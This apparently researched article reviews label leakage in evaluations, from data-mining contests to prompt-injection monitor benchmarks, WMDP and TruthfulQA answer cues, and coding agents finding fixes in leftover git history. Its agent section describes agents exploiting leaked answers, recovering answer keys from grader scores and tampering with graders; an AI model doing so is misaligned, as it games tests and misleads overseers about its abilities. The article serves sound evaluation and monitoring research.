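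The way people enter a dataset can reveal the label, even when no field identifies where a record came from. In the Data Skeptic podcast interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Perlich describes an attempt at Amazon to use customers' purchases in other categories to predict who would buy jewellery. The best prospects appeared to be customers who had bought nothing else. People entered the database only by buying something, so a customer with no other purchases must have bought jewellery.

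### A hidden network that anyone could look up

In the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge, the answers were available in the original source of the data. The organizers had copied part of the contact network of the photo-sharing site Flickr. The copied part had about 1.1 million users and 7.2 million links. They replaced the users' names with random numbers and set aside 8,960 test links, half of them real links removed from the data and half invented. Contestants had to say which were real. During the contest, they learned on its forum that the data came from Flickr.

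Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011), in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, explain how they won by downloading a larger part of Flickr and matching the numbered users to real accounts. They began with the 20 most-followed users in each network and measured how much each pair's followers overlapped. The pattern of overlaps was similar enough in both networks that they could match ten users by eye.

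A program then extended the matches outward. For each unmatched contest user, it searched for the Flickr account whose already matched neighbours overlapped most with that user's. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the square root of the product of the two users' matched-neighbour counts. If two users have nine matched neighbours each and share six of them, their overlap is 6/9, or 0.67. In its first stage, the program accepted a match if there were at least four shared neighbours, the overlap was at least 0.5 and the next-best account's overlap was at least 0.2 lower. Of about 120,000 matches made this way, 99.3% were correct.

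Once both users were identified, the team could look up the link in its own copy of Flickr. This settled 57.0% of the test links with 98.7% accuracy. For another 18.7%, the users had several possible identities, but all of them led to the same answer, which was right 98.1% of the time. The team used an ordinary prediction model for the rest.

The full entry had an AUROC of 0.981. The team's prediction model alone scored 0.953 on the whole test set, so looking up the answers added 0.028. The full benefit was larger, because the team had trained the model partly on test links whose answers it had already recovered. The runner-up scored 0.969 by prediction alone, so it was hard to tell from the final ranking that the top two entries had used different methods.

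Narayanan and colleagues told the organizers what they had done and offered to withdraw, but the organizers accepted the entry. Less honest contestants could train an ordinary-looking model on recovered test answers and submit only the model. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that inspecting the source code would reliably catch this.

### A stock contest with two rankings

In the 2010 INFORMS contest, the data leaked information about the future rather than about its source. Entrants had to predict whether a stock's price would rise or fall over the next 60 minutes. The contest's chair announced that they would receive stock prices and other market data at five-minute intervals and be ranked by AUROC (Duclos-Gosselin, 2010).

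KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010) gives an overall ranking and a separate one for entries "not using future information". None of the top three teams overall appears in the top three of the separate ranking. According to a contestant's blog post, republished as R-bloggers' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software*, most of the leading entrants had used future information to find the right time lag between price movements. Neither account gives scores, so they do not show how much the leak improved performance. Perlich's rule of thumb is that an AUROC above 0.55 in predicting the stock market means something is wrong.

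### Why contests expose leaks that ordinary research misses

Researchers ordinarily have little reason to look for leaks, because a leak raises their own scores. In a competition, contestants can win by finding a leak, and they can publish it without embarrassment because someone else prepared the data. Many teams also predict the same hidden labels, so an implausibly large lead is easy to notice.

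Rosset and colleagues warn that modellers use leaks unknowingly more often outside contests than in them. They recommend deciding in advance what a reasonable model should score, and investigating results far above or below that. They also recommend studying the data with few preconceptions, which led them to plot the patient number even though it looked unpromising. Perlich told Data Skeptic that adding this number to the model allowed her to prove the data unfit for practical use.

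Contest results are still a poor way to detect leaks that help every entrant. The image measurements in the KDD Cup probably raised all the scores, so no one could detect the leak from the ranking. The winners found it only through a separate experiment.

### Attacks from one dataset, ordinary text from another

AI developers use classifiers to catch harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in an email or web page for an AI agent to read). Researchers often build the training and test data for these classifiers by merging existing datasets, many of which contain only one class. For example, AdvBench consists of harmful requests and the Enron collection of ordinary business emails. A classifier can therefore separate attacks from harmless text by recognizing which dataset each example came from.

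Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) measured how such classifiers perform on a dataset not used to train them. The classifiers were probes that read a language model's activations at the end of a prompt. The benchmark combines about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the prompts are malicious. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious, five were entirely harmless and six were mixed.

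A prompt's dataset alone reveals much about its label. Fomin's counts imply that a classifier would have an AUROC of about 0.97 if it identified each prompt's dataset perfectly and scored the prompt only by the share of attacks in that dataset.

Fomin compared two ways of testing. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. The other method trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

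| Language model read by the probe | AUROC, random split | AUROC, each dataset left out in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four models score almost the same on the random split, but their scores differ clearly on the stricter test. The stricter test also reveals failures on particular kinds of attack. The Llama probe found 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections aimed at agents, without training on it, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model found none. The Llama probe caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

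It is unclear how much of the drop comes from source recognition. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the Llama activations with 89.1% accuracy, and from another representation of those activations with 96.6% accuracy. Using only whether a prompt was malicious, it could have reached at most about 23%, so the datasets clearly differ in other ways. But an unfamiliar dataset may also contain unfamiliar attacks, which would be hard to detect even without leakage.

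One mixed dataset, which Fomin calls jayavibhav, helps separate these explanations. Half of its prompts are malicious, so recognizing the dataset doesn't reveal a prompt's label. Accuracy on it still fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when it was absent from training, so the probe must have lost something else, perhaps familiarity with the attacks or with patterns in the wording of each class in that dataset. The Enron emails are all harmless, so part of the drop in accuracy on them, from 99.2% to 82.6%, could come from the probe no longer recognizing the collection.

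Fomin also looked for individual features that behaved like shortcuts. Of the 50 most influential features in one version of the classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight, or reversed direction, when a particular dataset was left out of training. Deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the fall.

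The scoring method could also exaggerate it slightly, because Fomin pooled the predictions of 17 separately trained classifiers before calculating the AUROC. Leaving out an all-malicious dataset lowers the share of attacks in the training data, which tends to lower the scores the classifier gives to that dataset's attacks. Perlich describes the same artefact in ordinary cross-validation on small samples. Fomin's classifiers give the two classes equal weight, which should reduce the problem but does not make their scores fully comparable.

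*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a similar fall in accuracy, from 100% on a random split to 75.5% when three types of attack were absent from training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, so near-duplicates may explain part of the perfect score. Because the stricter split holds out types of attack rather than whole datasets, other attacks from the same dataset can remain in the training data. If they do, a classifier can pass this kind of test and still depend on how that dataset's prompts look.

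### The leave-one-source-out test

Fomin's second procedure is one part of a check that a test builder can run on any benchmark with several sources.

1. Count the positive and negative cases from each source, and calculate the score that the source alone would give.
2. Using cases with one label only, train a classifier to predict the source from the input. Success means that the input carries marks of its source.
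3. Leave out each source in turn, train on the others and score the system on the missing one.
4. Calculate the AUROC separately within each source that contains both labels.

The fourth step is the most direct because it compares cases from the same source. It needs a source with enough cases of each label, and many safety benchmarks don't have one. If a dataset contains only attacks, we can measure how many a monitor catches at a fixed threshold, but we can't compute AUROC, and a monitor that flags everything would catch them all.

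One of Fomin's comparisons shows why the harmless cases must come from the same source as the attacks. A judge model instructed to act as a security analyst caught 93% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts in the comparison. But it wrongly flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, a dataset that also contains emails with injections, so it was hardly distinguishing attacks from ordinary messages there.

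The drop in performance measured in the third step can be misleading. It will be too small if the held-out dataset shares a generator or template with another dataset, because the training data will still contain the same identifying features. It may be too large if the held-out dataset is unlike anything the system will encounter in use. A mixed dataset may combine smaller collections that each contain only one class, so the builder needs to trace each prompt to its original source before relying on the fourth step.

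Removing these marks after the dataset is built is difficult. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted which dataset an example came from. Accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points on one dataset of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent and by 1.75 overall. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Collecting examples of both labels from each source at the start is likely to work better, provided that the builder does not create the attacks through edits that leave their own trace.

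### When the source is a real signal

Differences between data sources can be useful. Some regions have more breast cancer than others, and a doctor would rightly take that into account. Rosset and colleagues suggest asking why a patient belongs to a group. If she is in the group because she has cancer, as at a treatment centre, her membership reveals the label. If she is in it because she lives in a region where cancer is common, her region is a legitimate input, but the model should receive the region itself rather than a range of patient numbers that happens to correspond to it.

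Perlich accepts that a model could properly receive the site as an explicit input if it is intended only for the few sites that supplied its training data. Its score would then describe performance only at those sites. For any other hospital, the relevant score comes from testing on sites left out of training entirely.

The same distinction applies to a prompt monitor. Suppose that one web page in 100 contains an injection, but only one in 10,000 messages typed by a company's own staff does. The monitor can legitimately use the channel each text came from, because that information will also be available in real use. But if the benchmark takes all its attacks from web pages and all its harmless text from staff messages, a monitor can score perfectly by checking only the channel. In real use, that monitor would flag 99 harmless pages for every attack. A fair test would include harmless web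 pages in realistic proportions and report the score within each channel as well as the total.

Even a real difference between channels may not last, because attackers can change where they put their instructions. A disease doesn't shift between hospitals in response to a classifier, but an attacker who learns that a monitor treats ordinary-looking business emails as safe can put instructions in one.

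## Cues in the wording of questions and answers

A test can leak its labels even if every item comes from the same source. When one expert writes all the options for a multiple-choice question in a single sitting, the right options may still differ from the wrong ones in length, caution or detail. A model that has learned this difference can often choose correctly without seeing the question.

### How true and false options come to differ

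The correct option can end up longer than the others because its writer adds the conditions or exceptions that stop an expert from objecting to it, and has no reason to do this for a false option. Suppose a question asks why bread rises. The right option might be "yeast ferments sugars and releases gas, which the dough traps", and the wrong ones "the flour expands", "the water boils" and "the salt reacts". A person who had never baked and saw only the options would probably choose the longest one.

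Longer answers can also be the wrong ones. HaluEval QA tests whether models can recognize answers made up by a language model. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the made-up answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the correct answers. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and so contains the same cue.

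The correct option can also stand out because it is more detailed than the others. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines cybersecurity questions whose answers a model was supposed to have unlearned. An attack on the model raised its accuracy on 21 questions, and a language model asked to find a pattern in them suggested that the correct option was often the most detailed. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only 1 of the 7 on which the attack did not help. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they raise the possibility that some attacks restore a model's test-taking skill rather than the erased knowledge.

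### The partial-input baseline

The standard check for such cues is the partial-input baseline, which measures how well a model can score without an essential part of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, reduces every training and test example to that part, trains a new model on the reduced training examples and scores it on the reduced test examples.

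The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A system has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer depends on both sentences, but a simple classifier that saw only the second was right 67% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The crowdworkers who wrote the second sentences tended to use particular words when they wanted a contradiction.

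The usual check for wording cues in multiple-choice tests is to show only the answer options, without the question. A tester can do this by prompting a language model. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did so with four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model clearly did better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter.

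Training a classifier on the answer options usually finds more cues than prompting a model does. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the model scored 23% when only prompted and 41% after this training.

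Such a score means little until one compares it with chance. The trained classifier scored 39% on MMLU, an older test with four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. The two scores look alike, but guessing gives 25% on MMLU and only 10% on MMLU-Pro. Let s be the score, c the chance level and x the share of questions a system would have to know outright, guessing at random on the rest, to reach s. Then

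s = x + c(1 − x), so x = (s − c)/(1 − c)

For MMLU, x is 0.14/0.75, or 19%, and for MMLU-Pro it is 0.31/0.90, or 34%. The extra options in MMLU-Pro make guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, and a classifier can apparently recognize many of them as wrong.

### WMDP and its cue-prone questions

The most thoroughly examined case in safety testing is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues built it from four-option questions written by experts in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The questions test knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. Developers use the benchmark to estimate what a model knows and to check whether "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a trained model, has worked. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge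 to help with malicious use, but that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous.

The biology part has 1,273 questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, or about 586 correct answers. Random guessing would get about 318, give or take 15. By the formula above, the longest-option rule does as well as a system that knows 28% of the answers and guesses the others, although it uses no biology.

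O'Brien and colleagues then showed three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, or 31.8% of the test. Three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20 questions. Three models with these accuracies would all be right on about 179 if their successes were unrelated, so the models were clearly responding to something in the same sets of options. Memorization is an unlikely explanation for Llama 3.3, because its reported knowledge cutoff is three months before WMDP's release.

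O'Brien and colleagues set the 405 questions aside as cue-prone and called the other 868 the robust subset. They used both to test a safeguard that keeps a model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, either on ordinary data or on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some.

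| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 cue-prone questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two subsets imply 39.3% overall, slightly less than the published 39.91%.)

### Why cues make a safeguard look weaker

Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers on a four-option test, and a safeguard then erases all of this knowledge. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, its score falls from 55% to 25%. If cues let it guess correctly 46% of the time, its score falls from about 68% to 46%. The safeguard works perfectly in both cases, but in the second the model still scores 21 points above chance.

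A researcher could easily mistake those 21 points for surviving knowledge. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats 25% as the chance level for WMDP and lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) says accuracy on the test reflects whether a model "has truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge. As in other dangerous-capability tests, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is, in this case by hiding part of a safeguard's success.

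The *Deep Ignorance* results only partly fit this account. With the strong filter, the model scores 15 points above chance on the full test and 10 on the robust questions. With the weak filter, the figures are 16 and 9. A third or more of the apparent remaining knowledge therefore disappears without the cue-prone questions.

The filters, however, made more difference on the cue-prone questions than on the robust ones, with the strong filter lowering the score by 24 points on the former and 9 on the latter. If cues gave every model the same minimum score, the filters should have made less difference on the cue-prone questions, so the minimum evidently varies with the model. Both filtered models scored below the 46% they would have got on the full test by always choosing the longest option. The unfiltered model may also have used its knowledge of biology to reject implausible options, which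 the filtered models could no longer do. In that case, some of the 405 questions were measuring real knowledge, and deleting them removes evidence of that knowledge as well as the cues.

The weak filter removes 42% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the full test and 51% on the robust questions, so it looks weaker on the full test. The strong filter removes nearly the same share on both, 46% and 47%.

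The robust subset still contains cues, because a question stayed in it if any of the three models failed to guess the answer without seeing the question. The published accuracies imply that Llama 3.3 would get about 34% of the subset right without seeing the questions, roughly what the filtered models score with the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore built a second version that never shows the options together. The model assigns each answer a probability as a continuation of the question, and the answer with the highest probability after a correction for length counts as its choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions. The other 197 make sense only with all the options in view, for example when one option is "all of the above". In this format, the filtered models scored at about chance. The format is also harder for a model that has learned the answer, since it may assign more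 probability to a different wording, so a score at chance doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of the subject.

Comparing the two formats helped explain two odd results. Attacks that altered a filtered model's internal activations raised its score on the multiple-choice version but not on the version without options. Training on deliberately false documents about biology, which should have reduced the filtered models' knowledge, often raised their scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that in both cases the models had become better at exploiting the test's cues.

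A score can stay above 25% for reasons other than cues. *SHRED* (2026) finds that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge that is not in the texts researchers are given to erase. A model could still answer those questions after an unlearning method had removed everything in the texts.

### TruthfulQA and its revision

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) wrote its 817 questions mainly for free-form answers, but many researchers used a multiple-choice version with one true answer and several false ones. In January 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja) showed that two simple rules could find the true answer in most cases without using the question.

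One rule eliminates any option that implies another. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The other rule picks the odd one out, because several false options often repeat the same misconception in different words, while the true option contradicts it. On a sample of 256 questions, where random guessing gives 22.4% accuracy, the two rules together could reach 79.6% in theory. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 66.6% when it applied them without seeing the questions.

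*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025), the benchmark team's response, introduces a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer, chosen to be similar in length and format where possible. It recommends using this version from now on but says past scores are probably valid. It argues that the extra options in the original set can't have revealed much about the correct answer, because nearly all models did better with two options. This is weak evidence, since guessing alone gives 50% with two options and less than half that with the original set. The paper also reports that models performed very similarly on the two versions, which is better evidence that the shortcut did not determine how models compared with each other.

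The revision removed the odd-one-out rule but not the differences in style. Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier, which was not given the question, chose the true answer in 83% of the new pairs. Namjoo and colleagues' classifier used only six numbers about each answer, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary but not content. It classified 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715.

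Most of the signal came from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, according to the *Judging by the Cover* project page. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This pattern arises because the questions concern misconceptions, and the true answer is often that nothing happens. But a model that has only learned to prefer denials will still look truthful.

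TruthfulQA is still widely used. Namjoo and colleagues list two major testing packages that include it, along with several evaluation suites and public leaderboards. In September 2026, the six-number classifier's 68.9% was higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one leaderboard. The comparison is loose because those models answered questions, while the classifier sorted answers. Still, a truthfulness score in that range is not very informative unless the question-blind score is reported with it.

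### Fitting a classifier to the test itself

Many benchmarks have no training data, so testers have to use the test questions to find out what a model could learn from patterns in the benchmark. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this for tests about images and videos in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They train a text-only model on the test's questions and answers, using cross-validation so that no question is scored by a model that trained on it. If the model scores high on a question, they flag it as answerable without the image or video.

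They then subtract what the same model scored before training. The difference shows how much the model gained from patterns in the test, as opposed to general knowledge it already had. On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and rooms in videos, training added 17.9 points. One such pattern is that over half of the benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level subjects, training added nothing, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. GPT-4o probably answered those from knowledge, and deleting predictable questions would not have helped.

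Prompting a model without training it would not have revealed the problem in VSI-Bench. Before training, the text-only model scored 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2% on those in MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the images. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

A designer who has found exploitable questions can rewrite or prune them. Pruning means removing the worst questions, refitting the classifier and repeating, because each removal changes which of the remaining questions are predictable. Brown and colleagues also compare pruning with removing the same number of questions at random, since any smaller test will give somewhat different scores. When they cut 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written filters, the advantage that a fine-tuned model gained from seeing the video rose from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random removal left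 it at 12.4, and their automated pruning raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

Namjoo and colleagues pruned TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, which lowered their classifier's AUROC to 0.528. To measure the effect of pruning, they trained truth classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the style of a true one. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B got 26.7% right after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned one. On pairs written without regard to style, its accuracy barely changed. The classifier had clearly learned less of the cue from the pruned data, but 45% is still below chance, so some of the cue probably remained.

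Pruning removes only the cues that the chosen classifier can detect. Cleaning the commonsense test HellaSwag to make GoldenSwag lowered the score that models could reach when prompted with the options alone. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, up from 87% on HellaSwag. Pruning can also distort a test's coverage. The shorter TruthfulQA keeps 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 3 of 16 about nutrition, but all 9 in the category "subjective".

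Running the check before release takes little effort. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) applies it to a new dataset of replies graded from cold to warm. Seven surface counts, such as the number of words, correctly predicted which of three grades a reply had 65.6% of the time, and the warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. The paper reports these figures as a known weakness of the dataset and calls such an audit "a natural acceptance gate".

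### Can a model succeed without the question by reasoning?

Balepur and colleagues argue that when a model answers correctly without seeing the question, the test is not necessarily faulty. A capable model might infer the question from the options and then answer it, which takes knowledge and reasoning. In their 2024 experiments, they asked models to do this in two explicit steps. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of these, the invented question matched the original in meaning. They concluded that inferring the question explains some, but not all, of the success.

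Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, extended the argument to 12 newer models. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. The researchers then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model tried to guess the hidden question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it then chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. The models relied on superficial cues more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Although the written reasoning passed three standard checks, the researchers treat it as soft evidence because it may not show how a model reached its answer.

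The researchers also found simple cues in the answer options. In one question, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model answered incorrectly.

This objection shows that a high score without the question doesn't prove that the test is broken or that the model knows nothing. It fits the *Deep Ignorance* results, where the model that had read about biological threats did much better on the cue-prone questions than the models that hadn't. But the score is still a flawed measure of what a model could tell a malicious user, who would not supply four possible answers with the right one among them. However the model uses the options, they leak information about the answer that would be missing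 in real use.

Even if a question contains a cue, a model that sees the whole question may answer it without using the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies models that look for the mistake in an AI agent's record, tests whether models use a cue by moving it within the record while leaving the mistake in place. If the model's answer changes, the cue caused the change. A test builder could do the same with a multiple-choice question by lengthening a wrong option without making it true.

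### Why a low baseline does not prove a test clean

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, show that a test can pass a partial-input check and still be trivially easy to cheat. They added a code word to each sentence in a version of SNLI. If the first sentence contains A, B in the second sentence means "implies", F means "contradicts" and D means "neither". Other first sentences contain C or E, which reverse or shuffle these meanings. Neither code word is useful alone, so a classifier that sees one sentence can only guess, but a model that sees both can use the code words to get every answer right.

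A milder case occurs naturally in SNLI. A classifier that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, equivalent to solving 15% of the pairs it had previously failed. With the noun "camera", for example, the classifier could correctly label "the young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because people in the training data who face a camera are usually smiling.

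The same could happen in a test of dangerous knowledge. If the right option tends to repeat a technical term from the question, a model can match the words without understanding them, and a check that hides the question cannot detect this. A low score on such a check therefore rules out only the cues that the particular classifier could find in the options. A high score is still good evidence that the options reveal something about the answer, whether the model uses style or inference to find it.

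### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options from multiple-choice questions. The model answers in its own words, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as the stored reference answer. They tested this on hard problems from MATH, where a program can verify the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the program, a small matching model scored 0.97. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because models could get credit for answers they could not produce without the options.

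This method requires questions specific enough to have one right answer without a list of options, so many existing items would have to be rewritten or dropped. It also does not remove cues in the question itself, such as an instruction to lie in a test of a lie detector.

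## Answers left within reach of AI agents

A careful reader can find cues in the wording of a question, but that wording is only a small part of an AI agent's input. The agent can list directories, open files, run programs, read the error messages they produce and, in many tests, search the web. Anything it finds this way can shape its answer, so a leak can exist even if the prompt contains no cues.

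Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an open-source program. The prompt describes the bug, and a container (a packaged copy of the program with everything needed to run it) holds the code. A grader then runs hidden tests on the repaired program. The project's own programmers fixed this bug long ago, so the agent might find their fix, or something equivalent, in several ways.

| Where the answer is | How it got there |
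|---|---|
| A file, a feedback message or an error message | The test builder stored the reference answer in the container, or the software running the test printed it |
| A later version of the code | The builder rolled the code back to the day before the fix but kept the later versions in its history |
| The open web | Someone published the fix, a walkthrough or the benchmark itself |
| The grader | The agent can open the hidden tests, or can work out the answer from the scores it receives |

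Finally, an agent can work out the answers from its scores, without access to any file. If a task has 100 yes-or-no answers and the grader reports the number correct after each attempt, the agent can change one answer at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. This reveals the whole answer key in about 100 attempts.

An agent might also tamper with a grader, for instance by switching off a check. This is not label leakage, because the agent gains points without learning anything about the answer. Hamin and Edelman make a similar distinction in a 2025 account of cheating written for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. They call it "solution contamination" when a model gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a gap in the scoring.

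### The same tasks with and without the leak

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks based on past changes to real software projects. Each task's container shows the code as it stood before the change, but the project history in the released containers still included later versions, including the one with the fix. An agent could find the answer while reading the history to understand the code, as programmers often do.

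Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* by preparing a second set of containers with identical working files but all history after the starting point removed. Internet access was off, so the history was the only known way to look up the fix. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, averaged over repeated runs.

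| Model | Released container | Cleaned container | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75 | 43.39 | 14.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45 | 50.58 | 6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67 | 50.01 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90 | 56.58 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40 | 49.68 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70 | 45.22 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57 | 57.45 | 1.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58 | 53.70 | 0.88 |
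| GPT-5.2 | 56.47 | 55.90 | 0.57 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.37 | 45.82 | 0.55 |
| Grok 4.2 | 51.57 | 51.02 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 53.87 | 53.51 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.26 | 44.10 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.15 | 50.10 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44 | 47.68 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00 | 54.50 | −0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.43 | 50.04 | −0.61 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so a difference below roughly 2.3 points could be due to chance. Only four models show a larger difference. The largest inflation given in the paper's summary is 6.9 points, but its separate results for the Qwen models include one twice as large. Qwen3-Coder Next drops from third to last among the 17 models.

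The formula from the first section helps explain why the models differ so much. The inflation is f × u × (1 − p), where p is the true success rate, estimated by the cleaned score. Dividing the inflation by 1 − p gives f × u, the share of otherwise failed tasks that a model passed because of the leak. This share is 25% for Qwen3-Coder Next (0.1436/0.5661), 14% for Opus 4.6 and almost zero for Sonnet 4.5. All the models had the same containers, so the differences probably come mostly from u, which depends on how often a model reads the history and uses what it finds.

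Changing the prompt can raise u sharply. Gupta and colleagues reran the four Qwen models in the released containers, adding an instruction to consult the project's history before editing.

| Model | Cleaned container | Released container | Released, told to read the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 43.39 | 57.75 | 64.51 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 49.68 | 51.40 | 66.81 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.68 | 47.44 | 55.51 |
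| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 45.22 | 46.70 | 48.91 |

With the ordinary prompt, the leak would have seemed to hardly affect Qwen3.6 27B, but with the instruction the model scored 17 points above its cleaned result. Some of that gain may be legitimate, since the older history can also help a programmer. A run with the same instruction in the cleaned container would separate the two effects, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

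### Why a rerun is better than subtracting suspicious successes

Evaluators could instead search the records of a finished test and count every success that used the leak as a failure, but this can score a model too low. Gupta and colleagues counted the attempts in which a model displayed the exact stored fix and then solved the task. For GPT-5.4, these made up 5.33% of all attempts. Treating them as failures would lower its score from 59.90 to 54.57, below the 56.58 it achieved in the cleaned container. GPT-5.4 apparently would have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

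For Opus 4.6, the same subtraction gives 52.78, above its cleaned score of 50.58. The count misses attempts in which the model learned the fix indirectly, for instance from a neighbouring version or a description of the change. Both discrepancies are only about two points, so chance could explain part of them. But the two errors are likely to recur in other tests, and rerunning a test without the leak avoids both errors.

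Gupta and colleagues were also testing a new harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and compared their results with the developers' published scores. Qwen3-Coder Next at first seemed to do far better with their harness, scoring 57.75 against a published 44.3. In the cleaned container the model scored 43.39, so the harness gave no visible advantage.

Removing only the later history keeps the legitimate part of the input. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) takes a blunter approach in its own coding tests, barring agents from fetching web pages and from inspecting a project's history in the usual ways. If an agent can't be configured to obey the history rule, any successful run that breaks it counts as a failure. The team accepts that agents can't follow the links in some bug reports. A run can also fail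 this way when the agent looked only at old versions, which a programmer could properly have consulted.

### What an audit of 147 training environments found

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe leaks in the environments that the company General Reasoning used to train a model to work in teams of agents. Each environment is a set of tasks with tools and a grader that returns a reward. During training, the researchers examined records of the agents' sessions every one to three days and confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

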